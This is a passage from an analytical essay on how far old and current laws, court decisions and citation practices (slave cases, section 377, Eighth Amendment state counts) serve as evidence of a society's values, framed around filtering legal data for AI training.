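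In *State v. Mann* (1829), Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction of a man who had shot Lydia, an enslaved woman, but expressed regret about the rule he was enforcing. He wrote that every person "in his retirement", meaning in private, must repudiate it as a principle of moral right. This is a claim about what people would think after quiet reflection. Ruffin may have wanted to look humane, but he was defending a master's power, so he had little reason to exaggerate how many people had moral objections to it.

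The jury's verdict is better evidence than the judge's expression of sorrow, because convicting a neighbour was harder than expressing regret. The jurors were local white men from Chowan County, where Harriet Jacobs was then a teenager in Edenton, and they had found Mann guilty of assaulting Lydia. Anyone who reads only the final holding will conclude that white North Carolinians accepted unlimited violence against enslaved people, but at least these twelve jurors did not.

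In *Justice Accused* (1975), the American legal scholar Robert Cover studied judges in free states who faced a similar conflict. He asked why men who opposed slavery, including Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts and Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court, sent people back to it under the Fugitive Slave Acts. He found that they tended to exaggerate the consequences of departing from the law, describe their task as more mechanical than it was, and place responsibility on others, such as the framers of the Constitution. Cover thought these habits helped them live with what they were doing, and that judges sometimes had more room to favour liberty than they admitted.

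In 1859, for example, Chief Justice Joseph Swan of Ohio cast the deciding vote to leave two men in jail for rescuing a fugitive slave. He wrote that if a frightened slave came to him for protection, he might forget his allegiance to the law and hide the slave. Ohio's Republicans then declined to nominate him for another term. His opinion shows that he sympathized with fugitives but put his duty as a judge first. The party's decision suggests that many of its members disagreed with that priority.

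When a judge regrets a result, the holding is poor evidence of that judge's own moral views. The regret is some evidence of them, though the judge risked little by writing it. Judges who express regret usually also claim that the law left them no choice, but Cover's work gives us reason to doubt that claim. Ruffin wrote in *Mann* that a master's power must be absolute, yet in 1839 he upheld the death sentence of an owner who had tortured an enslaved woman to death.

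### Section 377

Dissent is harder to find in the record when foreign officials wrote the law. India and many other former colonies kept section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, or offences based on it, after independence. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Myanmar still have it under the same number, decades after Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967.

Two cross-country studies have measured this inheritance. In 2013 Victor Asal, Udi Sommer and Paul Harwood found that countries with common-law systems were more likely to outlaw homosexual acts. In 2014 Enze Han and Joseph O'Mahoney studied 185 countries and found that former British colonies were much more likely to have such laws than other former colonies or other states in general, even after allowing for other likely influences. Most French colonies never received a ban, because France had dropped its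 own sodomy offence in 1791. Knowing which power colonised a country therefore helps a great deal to predict whether it banned gay sex at independence.

Han and O'Mahoney also tested whether British rule had set these societies more firmly against homosexuality. They found that former British colonies did not systematically take longer to repeal their bans than the former colonies of other European powers. So a colonial origin better explains why a country first had the law than why it kept it.

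Polls suggest that the public in Singapore had come to support a colonial law. The colonial government added section 377A, on "gross indecency" between men, in 1938. In a 2018 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 55% of Singaporeans supported keeping it and 12% opposed it. Support had fallen to 44% by 2022, when Parliament voted to repeal the section.

India took a longer route. The Delhi High Court held in 2009 that section 377 could not apply to consenting adults, but two judges of the Supreme Court reversed this in 2013 and left the matter to Parliament. In 2015 the lower house voted 71 to 24 against letting a member introduce a bill to change the section. In *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India* (2018), five judges of the Supreme Court unanimously read the section down, which means they kept the text but narrowed what it covered. It still applied to sex without consent and sex with children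 or animals.

The judges held that a court must follow "constitutional morality", the principles of equality and dignity in India's constitution, rather than popular morality. They did not claim that most Indians agreed with them. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 37% of Indians thought society should accept homosexuality, up from 15% earlier in the decade. So the colonial law may have been closer to majority opinion than the judgment that ended it. The judgment is better evidence of considered values if the judges were right about what Indians' own commitment to equality implies. We can't learn from either text alone how many Indians agreed with it.

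### Shared intuitions about crime

Some researchers have found close agreement between law and ordinary moral judgement, even across thousands of years. In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick describe an experiment they published in 2020. Participants judged the seriousness of offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, and China's Tang Code, about 1,400 years old, without seeing the punishments. The more serious they judged an offence to be, the harsher its punishment in the code tended to be. UCF's *New Study Offers Clues to Origin of Laws* adds that the participants came from the United States and India and that some rated offences from Pennsylvania's modern criminal code instead.

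The use of ancient codes answers an objection to earlier research. Americans who rank crimes much as American law does may have learned the ranking from the law. Few people today know anything about the law of Eshnunna, so Sznycer and Patrick infer that lawmakers and laypeople draw on the same intuitions about justice, and think these intuitions are part of human nature.

Sznycer and Patrick excluded codes that survive only in fragments and codes with punishments that they could not place on one scale, such as exile and burning. More importantly, they compared ancient lawmakers with modern participants. Agreement between the two makes it more likely that ordinary people in Eshnunna felt the same way, but nobody collected ratings from those people.

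A good overall match between a legal code and people's intuitions can obscure an unjust law, as one Tang rule shows. A master who killed a slave innocent of any offence faced one year of penal servitude and could pay a fine instead. This was a minor offence under the code, but participants judged it very serious. Sznycer and Patrick report the discrepancy and note that participants' intuitions were generally accurate.

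Suppose that lawmakers and participants rank twenty offences from most to least serious. They agree on the order of nineteen, but the participants put the killing of a slave first and the lawmakers put it last. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, would still be about 0.71. A researcher could truthfully report a strong correlation even though the two groups disagree completely about the rule that matters most to a slave.

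The test did include at least one rule about status, and that rule produced a striking failure. But participants were rating offences, so the test could not include the rules that created status. The clause in the Virginia act of 1662 that made a child enslaved or free according to its mother's status defines no offence, and neither does the rule that a husband owned his wife's personal property. A list of crimes and penalties leaves out most of slave law and coverture.

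Research on modern crimes has the same gap. Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), argue that people across demographic groups and cultures share detailed intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. They asked participants to rank 24 short descriptions of wrongdoing by how much punishment each deserved. Agreement among participants in one of their studies was about 0.95, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was much weaker on other matters they tested, such as drugs. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, adds that people agree on which of two acts is worse, but not on the exact sentence for either.

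The American law professors Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) reply in *A Core of Agreement* that judgements of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups, even if the mental processes behind them are largely universal. They point out that Robinson and his colleagues designed their method to exclude the contested aspects of core offences. Jones and Kurzban reply in *Intuitions of Punishment* that culture and variation help form these intuitions, alongside evolution. The two sides are closer than they first appear, but they still disagree about how much people's agreement about wrongdoing covers.

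The contested aspects of old law matter most. Old criminal law is good evidence that people condemned theft and rape, but much worse evidence about whom they thought could be a victim. Nearly everyone in South Carolina could have agreed that theft was wrong, but its courts treated a person who helped a slave escape as a thief who had taken an owner's property, and did not treat the owner as a thief for taking the slave's labour. English judges agreed for centuries that rape was a grave crime before they accepted that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife.

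### Whether policy follows opinion today

In a modern democracy nearly every adult can vote, and researchers can compare government policy with polls. The best-known comparison is by the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the government did over the following four years. They estimated how strongly the outcome depended on the preferences of each of three groups, holding the other two constant: people with median incomes, people at the 90th income percentile, and interest groups. The estimate was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.03, close to zero, for people with median incomes.

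Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, doubts that the method can separate the influence of the two income groups, since their preferences correlate at 0.78 even after a correction for survey error. He simulated data in which median earners had a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The method still estimated their effect as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. He also found that median earners got their way on 47% of the 185 questions where the two groups took opposite sides.

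This dispute is about who influenced Congress, which is a separate question from whose values its decisions are evidence of. The affluent and median earners agreed on about 90% of the questions. Even if Congress had listened only to the affluent, its decisions would still have been some evidence of what median earners wanted, as long as the two groups agreed. Slave states had no such overlap between the people who made the law and the people it bound most tightly. Other rich and middle-income countries may resemble the United States in this respect. *Rich Have a Slight Edge* reports a modest advantage for wealthier citizens, based on about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty countries.

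Laws often differ from majority opinion even when people's influence is not very unequal. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion, so states with more support for a policy were more likely to have it. But a state's policy matched what most of its residents wanted only about half the time.

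The two findings are compatible. Suppose that support for a policy is 45% in ten states, 55% in another ten and 65% in the last ten, and that only the last ten adopt it. Adoption follows opinion closely, yet the middle ten lack a policy that most people there want. In this example, any state that has the policy has majority support for it, but a state without the policy may have majority support too.

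A match rate also needs a baseline, since a government that tossed a coin would agree with the majority half the time. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* found that states chose the majority's preferred policy 59% of the time on ten prominent issues, only nine percentage points better than chance.

The newest national figures are similar. *Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) compared Congress's decisions on 103 important issues between 2006 and 2022 with very large surveys about the specific proposals. Congress did what most people wanted on 55% of the issues. The paper's counts also allow a rough estimate of a real likelihood ratio. Of the 95 measures that needed approval from both chambers, 69 had majority public support and 26 did not. Both chambers passed 35 of the popular measures (51%) and 8 of the unpopular ones (31%), a ratio of about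 1.6.

Passage is a weak signal of public support, but most of the measures that Congress passed were popular anyway. Of the 95 measures, 73% had majority support, compared with 81% of those that passed. A new federal law is likely to be popular mainly because leaders tend to put popular proposals forward. Most of the measures that failed were popular too, with majority support for 34 of the 52. Many of them passed the House but stalled in the Senate, where a minority can block most bills. The lack of a law is therefore poor evidence that Americans reject the idea.

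These issues were prominent and often divisive. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki expect that Congress would agree with the public more often if pollsters also asked about routine business. Pollsters rarely ask about old rules that nobody disputes, such as standard nutrition labels on food.

Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, tests the claim, which Nay borrowed from McAdams, that legislators follow public opinion because they want to keep their jobs. Citizens in 23 American states can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka compared legislators' 4,192 votes on 33 laws challenged this way with how their districts later voted on the same text. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with their district's opinion, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. They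 were no more likely to side with the district if they held a competitive seat or could run for re-election.

Matsusaka concludes that representation works mainly because voters choose people who already think as they do. This counts against the idea that legislators follow polls carefully. Statutes still have some value as evidence, because a legislature of people who resemble their voters will often vote as the voters would. Voters upheld 18 of the 33 laws in his sample. Somebody had objected to each of these laws strongly enough to organise a petition, so the 66% is probably lower than the rate for laws in general.

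Racial minorities can also lose more often than these averages suggest. Markarian, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking*, compared the views of 520,000 people with the outcomes of 134 items before Congress. On average, white, Black, Latino and Asian American respondents all got what they wanted slightly less than half the time, with small gaps between the groups. But when Republicans controlled the government, Black respondents lost 7 to 9 percentage points more often than white respondents. This gap is far smaller than the one between slaveholders and slaves, though laws passed while one party was in control may be a worse record of what Black Americans wanted than the average implies.

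All of these studies treat majority opinion as the standard, which suits a question about collective values. But people's considered values may differ from both the polls and the law. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) found that people in many countries generally want more public spending in most areas and lower taxes for most citizens. Governments that follow these wishes run growing deficits and accumulate debt. Respondents did not have to balance the budget, so their answers do not show that they are irrational. A legislature that raised taxes to pay for popular services would fail to match opinion on taxes, but its budget might be closer to what voters would choose once they had seen the figures. Matsusaka points out that referendums are somewhat better than polls in this respect, because voters have had a campaign to learn about a law and their votes decide whether it stands.

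## Do repeal and overruling mark out the unjust law?

Legislatures and courts often discard old law when opinion turns against it, so a developer could filter legal records by keeping only law that is still in force. This would take little work, because lawyers already track which law is in force, and the developer wouldn't have to make any moral judgements. It would remove the Virginia act of 1662 and the other slave codes. The filter works much less well for court decisions, because American judges still cite cases about enslaved people as precedent.

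### How often courts cite slave cases

In *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, Simard (2023) measured how much courts have used slave cases, the published decisions in which an enslaved person was a party or the property in dispute. Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, runs a database called the Citing Slavery Project with his students.

He searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions from before 1866 that contained the word "slave" or a variant. He drew 200 of the 16,587 results at random, checking that each was a slave case, and compared them with 200 drawn from all 197,183 of Westlaw's decisions from the period. Later courts had cited the slave cases 8.6 times on average and the general cases 14 times, but a few heavily cited decisions raised the general average, and the difference was not statistically significant. The medians were 5 for the slave cases and 4.5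 for the general cases. Southern courts may simply attract fewer citations, since the 94 general cases from slave states averaged only 6.8. He did not match the cases court by court, but there is no sign in the figures that judges have avoided slave cases.

He then counted indirect citations, using Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, a collection of about 6.7 million American decisions. Nearly 20,000 decisions cite a case that cites one of his 200 slave cases, or about 99 per slave case. At that rate, an estimated 11,000 slave cases would have about 1.1 million indirect citations. Together with the slave cases and the decisions that cite them directly, these would make up about 18% of all published American decisions.

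The 18% figure is rough and may well be too high. One modern decision can be two citations away from dozens of slave cases, and simple multiplication counts it once for each of them. Scaling up Simard's general sample in the same way gives about 27 million decisions, four times as many as the collection contains. The figure is also less remarkable than it sounds, because old cases of every kind are within a few citations of much of American law. By this method, 11,000 ordinary decisions from the same period would come out at about 25%. Simard also acknowledges that his data count a passing mention the same as a careful discussion, and include citations by judges who disapproved of the earlier case.

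Simard writes in The Conversation that his team has identified more than 12,000 slave cases and more than 40,000 decisions that cite them. The second number is well below the 75,000 to 110,000 he had estimated from his sample, so either the count is incomplete or the estimate was too high. In a February 2025 Associated Press story, Williams also gives more than 12,000 slave cases but only "more than 7,000 direct citations". He doesn't explain what the smaller number covers. In 2023, The State News, a student newspaper at the university, reported roughly 14,000 slave cases.

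Many of the citations have nothing to do with slavery. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the US Supreme Court overturned the kidnapping conviction of Edward Prigg, who had taken Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania into slavery in Maryland. Later courts have cited the decision 274 times, mostly on the division of power between the states and the federal government. In 2016 a federal appeals judge cited it in a case about gambling on college sports.

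### *Townshend v. Townshend*

John Townshend of Maryland owned more than fifty people. He came to believe that God would punish him if he did not free them, and in his will he gave them their freedom and all his property, including more than 1,400 acres. His brother and nephew contested the will, arguing that this belief was a delusion. They lost on five of six counts at trial and appealed.

In 1848 Maryland's highest court reversed a verdict for the will because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. The judges added that there was certainly testimony tending to prove that the will was the "direct consequence and offspring" of a delusion. A second trial also ended in a verdict for the will. The same court reversed that verdict in 1851, over a dissent, because the trial judge had excluded hearsay evidence that a witness to the signing, who had since died, had doubted Townshend's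 sanity. Some of the people named in the will also sued for their freedom. In 1856 the court upheld the rejection of their claim, relying on evidence that Townshend had been of unsound mind, and they remained enslaved.

The 1848 decision was one of the first in the United States to recognise what lawyers now call the insane delusion rule. It lets a court refuse to enforce a will that results from a belief so contrary to evidence and reason that it must come from derangement, even if the person who made the will was otherwise sane. American courts still apply the rule. In 2007 a Maryland appeals court called *Townshend* a "startling example" of how much American law and society had changed, but cited it as authority.

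Simard thinks the Maryland judges wanted to discourage owners from freeing people by will, which the state banned twelve years later. This is plausible, though he accepts that nobody can isolate slavery's influence on a single decision. The rule also has other origins. An English court had applied it in 1826 to a father with an irrational hatred of his daughter. Courts in Delaware and Kentucky discussed it before Maryland's did, and courts in New York and Pennsylvania adopted it soon afterwards without citing *Townshend*. People who abhor slavery can still want courts to set aside a will made under a delusion. The clearest sign of the Maryland judges' values is that they were ready to treat a slaveholder's fear of divine punishment as a symptom of madness.

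The rule still lets judges treat unpopular convictions as delusions. In 1947 New Jersey's highest court used it to reject the will of Louisa Strittmater, who had left her estate to the National Woman's Party, which was campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment.

The Maryland verdicts may be better evidence of local values than the appeal decisions. In two trials in a slave state, jurors found mostly or entirely in favour of a will that gave more than fifty people freedom and land. They may have been defending an owner's right to dispose of property as he liked, but they evidently did not find the owner's remorse absurd. Because the higher court reversed both verdicts, a filter that keeps only good law would drop them and keep the appeal judges' suspicions.

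### Why nobody marks these cases as bad law

Courts have had no reason to overrule *Townshend*, because they still accept its rule. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery without referring to any particular case. Even after abolition, American judges went on ordering buyers to pay what they owed under earlier contracts for the sale of people.

Citators, services such as Shepard's and KeyCite, rely mainly on how later courts have treated a case. A slave case that no later judge has criticised is therefore unlikely to carry a warning. In an earlier article, "Citing Slavery" (2020), Simard found that citators did not flag slave cases, and that judges who relied on a slave case failed to mention its connection with slavery 80% of the time.

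*Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice* (Ziff, 2023) gives an example from North Carolina. In 2004 the state's supreme court quoted an 1852 decision, *Armfield v. Moore*, on a principle at the foundation of "all fair dealing between man and man". The judges changed "man and man" to "persons" to make the wording more inclusive. They did not mention that the two sides in *Armfield* had been fighting over who owned a woman.

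In 2012 a North Carolina court cited *State v. Samuel* (1836) for the rule that the state does not recognise common-law marriage, in which a couple marry without a formal ceremony or licence. *Samuel* concerned two enslaved people, one of whom claimed the privilege that protects spouses from having to testify against each other. The court rejected the claim, partly because enslaved people could not make contracts and partly because recognising their marriages would have limited their owners' power. Most people today would have no moral objection to the rule but would be appalled by these reasons. An AI system that learned from the whole opinion as good law would learn the reasons along with the rule.

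### A label for slave cases

*The Bluebook*, a citation guide edited by American law students, now includes a rule about slave cases. The editors added Rule 10.7.1(d) to the twenty-first edition after its first printing, following a suggestion from Simard. In that edition, a writer citing a slave case adds "(enslaved party)" if an enslaved person was a party, or "(enslaved person at issue)" if the person was the subject of the dispute but not a named party. Other cases involving enslaved people need some other adequate description. The guide's example is *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Its citation also includes a note that a constitutional amendment superseded the decision.

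Because the rule appears in the part of the guide meant for academic writing, Ziff concludes that lawyers and judges don't have to follow it, even where court rules require them to use *The Bluebook*. He wants courts to adopt it themselves. Readers would then have some warning that a precedent might be unreliable, and writers would have to find out whether a case involved enslaved people before citing it. Some writers might choose a different case because what they found disturbed them, and others just to avoid the extra work. Ziff would welcome both, because he thinks every unnecessary citation helps make slave cases seem legitimate, but he does not want to ban such citations. Simard favours a general presumption against treating slave cases as ordinary precedent, though he told Williams that eliminating them would be impossible.

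The label would help a developer find slave cases, but it has two limits as a filter. It misses later decisions that took their rules from slave cases but involved no enslaved people. It also applies to every decision in which an enslaved person was a party, including those the enslaved person won. Bicoy, Maxwell and colleagues, who compiled the project's data on northern states, describe one such case, *Arabas v. Ivers* (1784). Jack, an enslaved man, had served in the Continental Army during the American Revolution with the consent of his owner, Ivers. After the war Ivers captured him and had him jailed in New Haven, but a Connecticut court set him free.

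A filter that dropped every labelled case would drop this one. But even here, the court reasoned that Ivers had given up his rights by letting Jack enlist. It did not reason that nobody could own Jack in the first place. The ruling is good evidence that the judges thought a soldier had earned his freedom, but much weaker evidence that they opposed slavery.

### Whether the facts taint the rule

The American law professors William Baude and Stephen Sachs criticised the *Bluebook* rule in a 2020 blog post. They argued that some slave cases state ordinary rules, because the legal system treated people like ordinary property. In their view, law always abstracts from the circumstances of particular disputes, and good lawyers can tell when slavery affected the result. If a court used its usual contract rules to decide whether a buyer had accepted delivery of an enslaved person, a modern court could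 apply the same rules to a delivery of timber without endorsing slavery.

Simard doubts that lawyers can be trusted to notice the difference. Many judges in slave states owned people or depended on the slave economy, and whatever their motives, their professional habits encouraged them to describe disputes in abstract terms.

He makes this case most persuasively with adverse possession, under which someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough becomes its owner. Southern judges were the first in America to extend this doctrine to movable property, in cases about enslaved people. In 1798 a South Carolina court protected a buyer who had held enslaved people for four years. In 1825 a Tennessee court warned that owners might otherwise use violence to take people back, and that the children of enslaved women would make the problem worse. An enslaved person was hard to hide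 for years, so an owner who searched would probably find out who held them. But a thief can easily hide a painting, and the doctrine has sometimes helped people keep stolen art.

One test for this kind of influence is whether judges favored the same rule in disputes that didn't involve enslaved people. In 1915 a New York court applied the rule to the rights to a stage version of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, citing slave cases alongside cases about horses and a piano. This suggests that the rule had some appeal apart from slavery, though some judges in the horse and piano cases may just have been following the earlier decisions.

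*Greenwood v. Curtis* (1810) is a harder case because the court stated an attractive principle and then reached an ugly result. An agent for the trader Benjamin Curtis bought a cargo from William Greenwood's slave ship, off what is now Guinea, promising 115 enslaved people in return, but delivered only 59. Curtis later acknowledged the rest as a debt, and Greenwood sued him in Massachusetts. The state's highest court said it would normally enforce a valid foreign contract, but not if doing so would harm the state or its citizens or set a "pernicious and detestable" example. It then ordered Curtis to pay, on the theory that by acknowledging the debt he had made a new agreement that was only about money.

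Massachusetts had banned its citizens from the slave trade in 1788 to protect "the rights of human kind". Judge Sedgwick dissented, arguing that the court owed no respect to an immoral contract. Simard suspects that the majority did not want to alarm northern merchants who traded with the South, but he offers no direct evidence.

Courts from Massachusetts to Arizona have cited *Greenwood* on when to enforce foreign contracts. Baude and Sachs's argument works well here, since a judge can refuse to enforce an immoral contract today without approving of what the Massachusetts court did. But anyone using the case as evidence of values needs to know its facts as well as its principle. The judges thought some contracts were too immoral to enforce, but the majority did not count a slave trader's contract among them. Most people would now agree with Sedgwick's dissent, but it was never good law.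 In 1951 a federal court in Utah mistook it for the majority opinion and cited it as good law.

Simard suggests that courts should reconsider a doctrine if slavery clearly influenced the decision behind it, the decision changed the law in an important way, and the doctrine still has bad effects. All three conditions matter to a judge deciding whether to keep a rule, but the first matters most to someone who only wants to know what the original judges valued.

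### Unjust rules that remain in force

Some unjust rules have survived long after lawmakers abandoned the doctrine behind them. By 1882 Parliament had dismantled much of coverture, but English husbands kept their immunity from prosecution for raping their wives. The rule came from Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, who wrote, without citing any earlier case, that a wife consented to sex when she married and could not withdraw that consent.

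In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords unanimously upheld the conviction of a man who had tried to rape his estranged wife. The judges declared that the marital immunity was no longer part of English law, reasoning that marriage had become a partnership of equals. A filter that kept only good law would have included Hale's rule in 1990 and excluded it in 1992. But British views about marriage had been changing for decades, and probably few people changed their minds in those two years.

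The last American states abolished the full marital rape exemption in 1993. In December 2023 India's parliament replaced the colonial penal code but kept an exception for husbands whose wives are at least eighteen. Keeping the exception is better evidence of what Indian legislators accept than its survival in the old code was, because they had to write it into a new law.

American land law still depends on the doctrine of discovery. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), a group of Tlingit people in Alaska sought compensation for timber that the federal government had sold from land they had long occupied. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to three, less than a year after it decided *Brown*. Relying partly on *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, it held that they had only permission to occupy the land and that the government could end this permission without paying them.

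In 1971 Congress granted Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars to settle their land claims. It did so partly to clear the way for an oil pipeline, so the settlement may not show that Americans had come to think the 1955 result unfair. In 2023 the Vatican repudiated the doctrine of discovery, whose early defenders had relied on papal decrees, but its views do not bind American courts. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Tee-Hit-Ton*, so the filter would keep it.

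### What the filter loses

Excluding repealed or overruled law would also remove some just laws. Parliament repealed the Slavery Abolition Act 1833 once it was no longer needed, so the filter would discard the law that ended slavery in most of the British Empire.

Courts can also overrule or reverse a decision that many people think was right. Between 2013 and 2018 the filter would have kept section 377 of the Indian Penal Code and dropped the Delhi High Court's judgment against it. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion. A Pew poll soon afterwards found that 57% of American adults disapproved of the Court's decision to overrule it. Judges usually overrule a decision because they think it misread the law, so overruling is weak evidence that the public has rejected the values in it.

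Even when a law deserved to be rejected, the reasons people gave for rejecting it are some of the best evidence of their values, and those reasons are hard to understand without the law itself. The Fourteenth Amendment begins by making nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen. Its drafters wrote this to undo *Dred Scott*, and a reader who didn't know that decision might mistake the sentence for a technicality.

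Law that is no longer in force can also help explain rights people still have. Williams describes a 2016 case in which an Iowa man accused of driving under the influence claimed the right to consult a lawyer in private. Three of the seven justices on the Iowa Supreme Court would have ruled for him, partly because resistance to the Fugitive Slave Acts had shaped the state's constitution. If a developer removed every trace of those acts, this argument would make little sense.

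### Whether language models recognise overruled cases

A developer who still wanted to use this filter would need a reliable way to identify overruled decisions in millions of documents. In October 2025 Li Zhang, Jaromir Savelka and Kevin Ashley published a test of how well language models do this, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. The models did worse on older cases than on modern ones. They also tended to rely on superficial clues, and in open-ended tasks they sometimes described a decision as overruling a later one. The weakness on older cases is a particular problem for this filter because those cases contain most of the law on slavery and coverture.

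*CaseFacts*, a benchmark published in January 2026, tests models on more than 6,000 claims about Supreme Court law, written in everyday language. For each claim, a model has to decide whether the Court's decisions support it, contradict it, or once supported it but have since been overruled. In practice, leading models had difficulty with this task. Unrestricted web search made their answers worse, because they retrieved unreliable material and relied on it.

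Stronger models released since then may make fewer of these mistakes. But both tests concern decisions that the Supreme Court has overruled. A model with a perfect score on them would still correctly classify *Townshend* as good law.

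## How courts decide which old laws count as evidence of values

The US Supreme Court regularly infers what Americans value, or used to value, from the statutes they passed. It looks at current law to decide which punishments are too cruel, and at law from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to decide whether the Constitution protects abortion or the carrying of guns. In all these cases the justices must decide which laws count, so they have had to build normative filters and defend them against colleagues who disagree.

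### Counting states

The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The US Supreme Court reads those words in light of "evolving standards of decency", a phrase from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), so a punishment that people accepted in 1791 may be unconstitutional now. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called legislation the "clearest and most reliable objective evidence of contemporary values".

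Johnny Paul Penry, an intellectually disabled man, faced execution in Texas for murder. Only two states with a death penalty barred executing people with intellectual disabilities, and another fourteen had no death penalty. The Supreme Court thought these sixteen states were too few to show a national consensus against such executions. Penry also cited polls, including one in Texas in which 86% of people supported the death penalty but 73% opposed using it on people with intellectual disabilities. Justice O'Connor gave more weight to the lack of a Texas statute, replying that public feeling might in time lead to legislation, which the Court could then rely on.

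The Court reversed its position in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), ruling six to three that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional. Since *Penry*, the number of death-penalty states that banned these executions had risen from two to eighteen. Another twelve states had no death penalty, bringing the total to thirty. Justice John Paul Stevens put less weight on the number than on "the consistency of the direction of change", since no state had gone back to allowing these executions. Texas still counted as a state that allowed them because the governor had vetoed a ban passed by the legislature in 2001.

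The Court also applies its own judgement, so the count alone did not decide the case. In *Atkins*, the Court asked whether executing intellectually disabled people would serve retribution or deterrence. Stevens thought executing them would do little for either, because they have more difficulty controlling impulses and foreseeing consequences.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court used the same method to ban executions for crimes committed before the age of eighteen. Thirty states again prohibited the practice, twelve by having no death penalty and eighteen by exempting juveniles. Only five states had changed their law since 1989, when the Court had allowed the execution of sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the slower change still mattered because it was all in the same direction, and he then relied on the immaturity of adolescents.

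Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in both cases. He counted only the thirty-eight states with a death penalty, of which eighteen, or 47%, exempted the group at issue. Including the other twelve states, he wrote in *Roper*, was like polling the Amish about electric cars. Whether he was right depends on what the count is meant to show. A state's ban on all executions is evidence that Americans oppose executing teenagers, but not that supporters of the death penalty think youth makes a difference.

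Scalia's larger objection was that the count of state laws was for show and that *Atkins* rested on "nothing but the personal views of its Members". *Graham v. Florida* (2010) gives his objection some support. Thirty-seven states allowed life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, and the Court banned it anyway. The majority pointed out that only eleven states imposed the sentence and that fewer than 130 people were serving it. How often courts impose a sentence may well be better evidence of values than a statute nobody uses, but the Court switched from counting laws to measuring their use in a case where counting laws would have favoured the other side.

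O'Connor's votes suggest that the number of states that had banned a practice mattered to at least one justice. She wrote *Penry*, joined the majority in *Atkins* after sixteen more states had banned executing people with intellectual disabilities, and dissented in *Roper* partly because she found the evidence of consensus weaker there.

### A count that legislators can change

In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court reviewed the death sentence of a man convicted of raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. Six of the fifty states had made child rape a capital crime. All six laws dated from 1995 or later, so this time the direction of change favoured the punishment. The five-to-four majority, again led by Justice Kennedy, thought six states too few to show a trend. It then relied on its own judgement that death is a disproportionate punishment for a crime against an individual when the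 victim survives.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Court had distorted its own evidence. In *Coker v. Georgia* (1977) it had banned execution for the rape of an adult woman, in language that many lawyers took to cover all rape. Legislators who favoured executing child rapists so had little reason to pass a law they expected courts to strike down. If he was right, the absence of such a law in forty-four states was weak evidence of what their residents thought. A Quinnipiac University poll taken a few weeks after the decision Alito dissented from found 55% of voters in favour of the death penalty for child rape.

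The Court had also left out of its count a 2006 act of Congress that made child rape a capital offence under military law. Neither side's lawyers had mentioned it. The majority refused to rehear the case. Scalia agreed that there was no point, because Americans' views on the subject "were, to tell the truth, irrelevant to the majority's decision".

A count of older statutes would have given a very different result, since many states once allowed execution for rape. States executed 455 men for rape between 1930 and 1964, and 405 of them were Black. Someone who read those statutes only as evidence of how seriously Americans regarded rape would miss how much the punishment depended on the accused man's race.

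Since 2023 several legislatures have passed laws allowing the death penalty for child rape, partly to change the count of states that permit it. Florida acted first, with a law that applies to adults who rape children under twelve. Its legislators wrote into the statute that *Kennedy* was "wrongly decided", and Governor Ron DeSantis said he wanted the Supreme Court to reconsider the case. Tennessee followed in 2024, and Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma in 2025. Oklahoma was already one of the six states counted in *Kennedy*, so the new laws bring the total to at least ten. In December 2023 a Florida prosecutor said he would seek a death sentence under the new law, but the defendant pleaded guilty and received life in prison. In 2026 *Kennedy* still barred states from carrying out death sentences under these laws.

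A law that a legislature passes to influence a court is weaker evidence of values than one it expects to enforce. Suppose legislatures adopt the penalty in 30% of the states where most people want it and 10% of those where most people do not, a likelihood ratio of 3. A campaign to overturn *Kennedy* then persuades another 25% of the legislatures in each group. The ratio falls to 55/35, or about 1.6. The law is also easy to pass, because a state that can't execute anyone under it doesn't have to pay for the trials or risk killing an innocent person.

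The new laws may still be popular. If Alito was right about *Coker*, the campaign is partly undoing an earlier distortion. Either way, once a court says it will measure values by counting statutes, legislators start writing statutes with the count in mind.

### Abortion law in 1868

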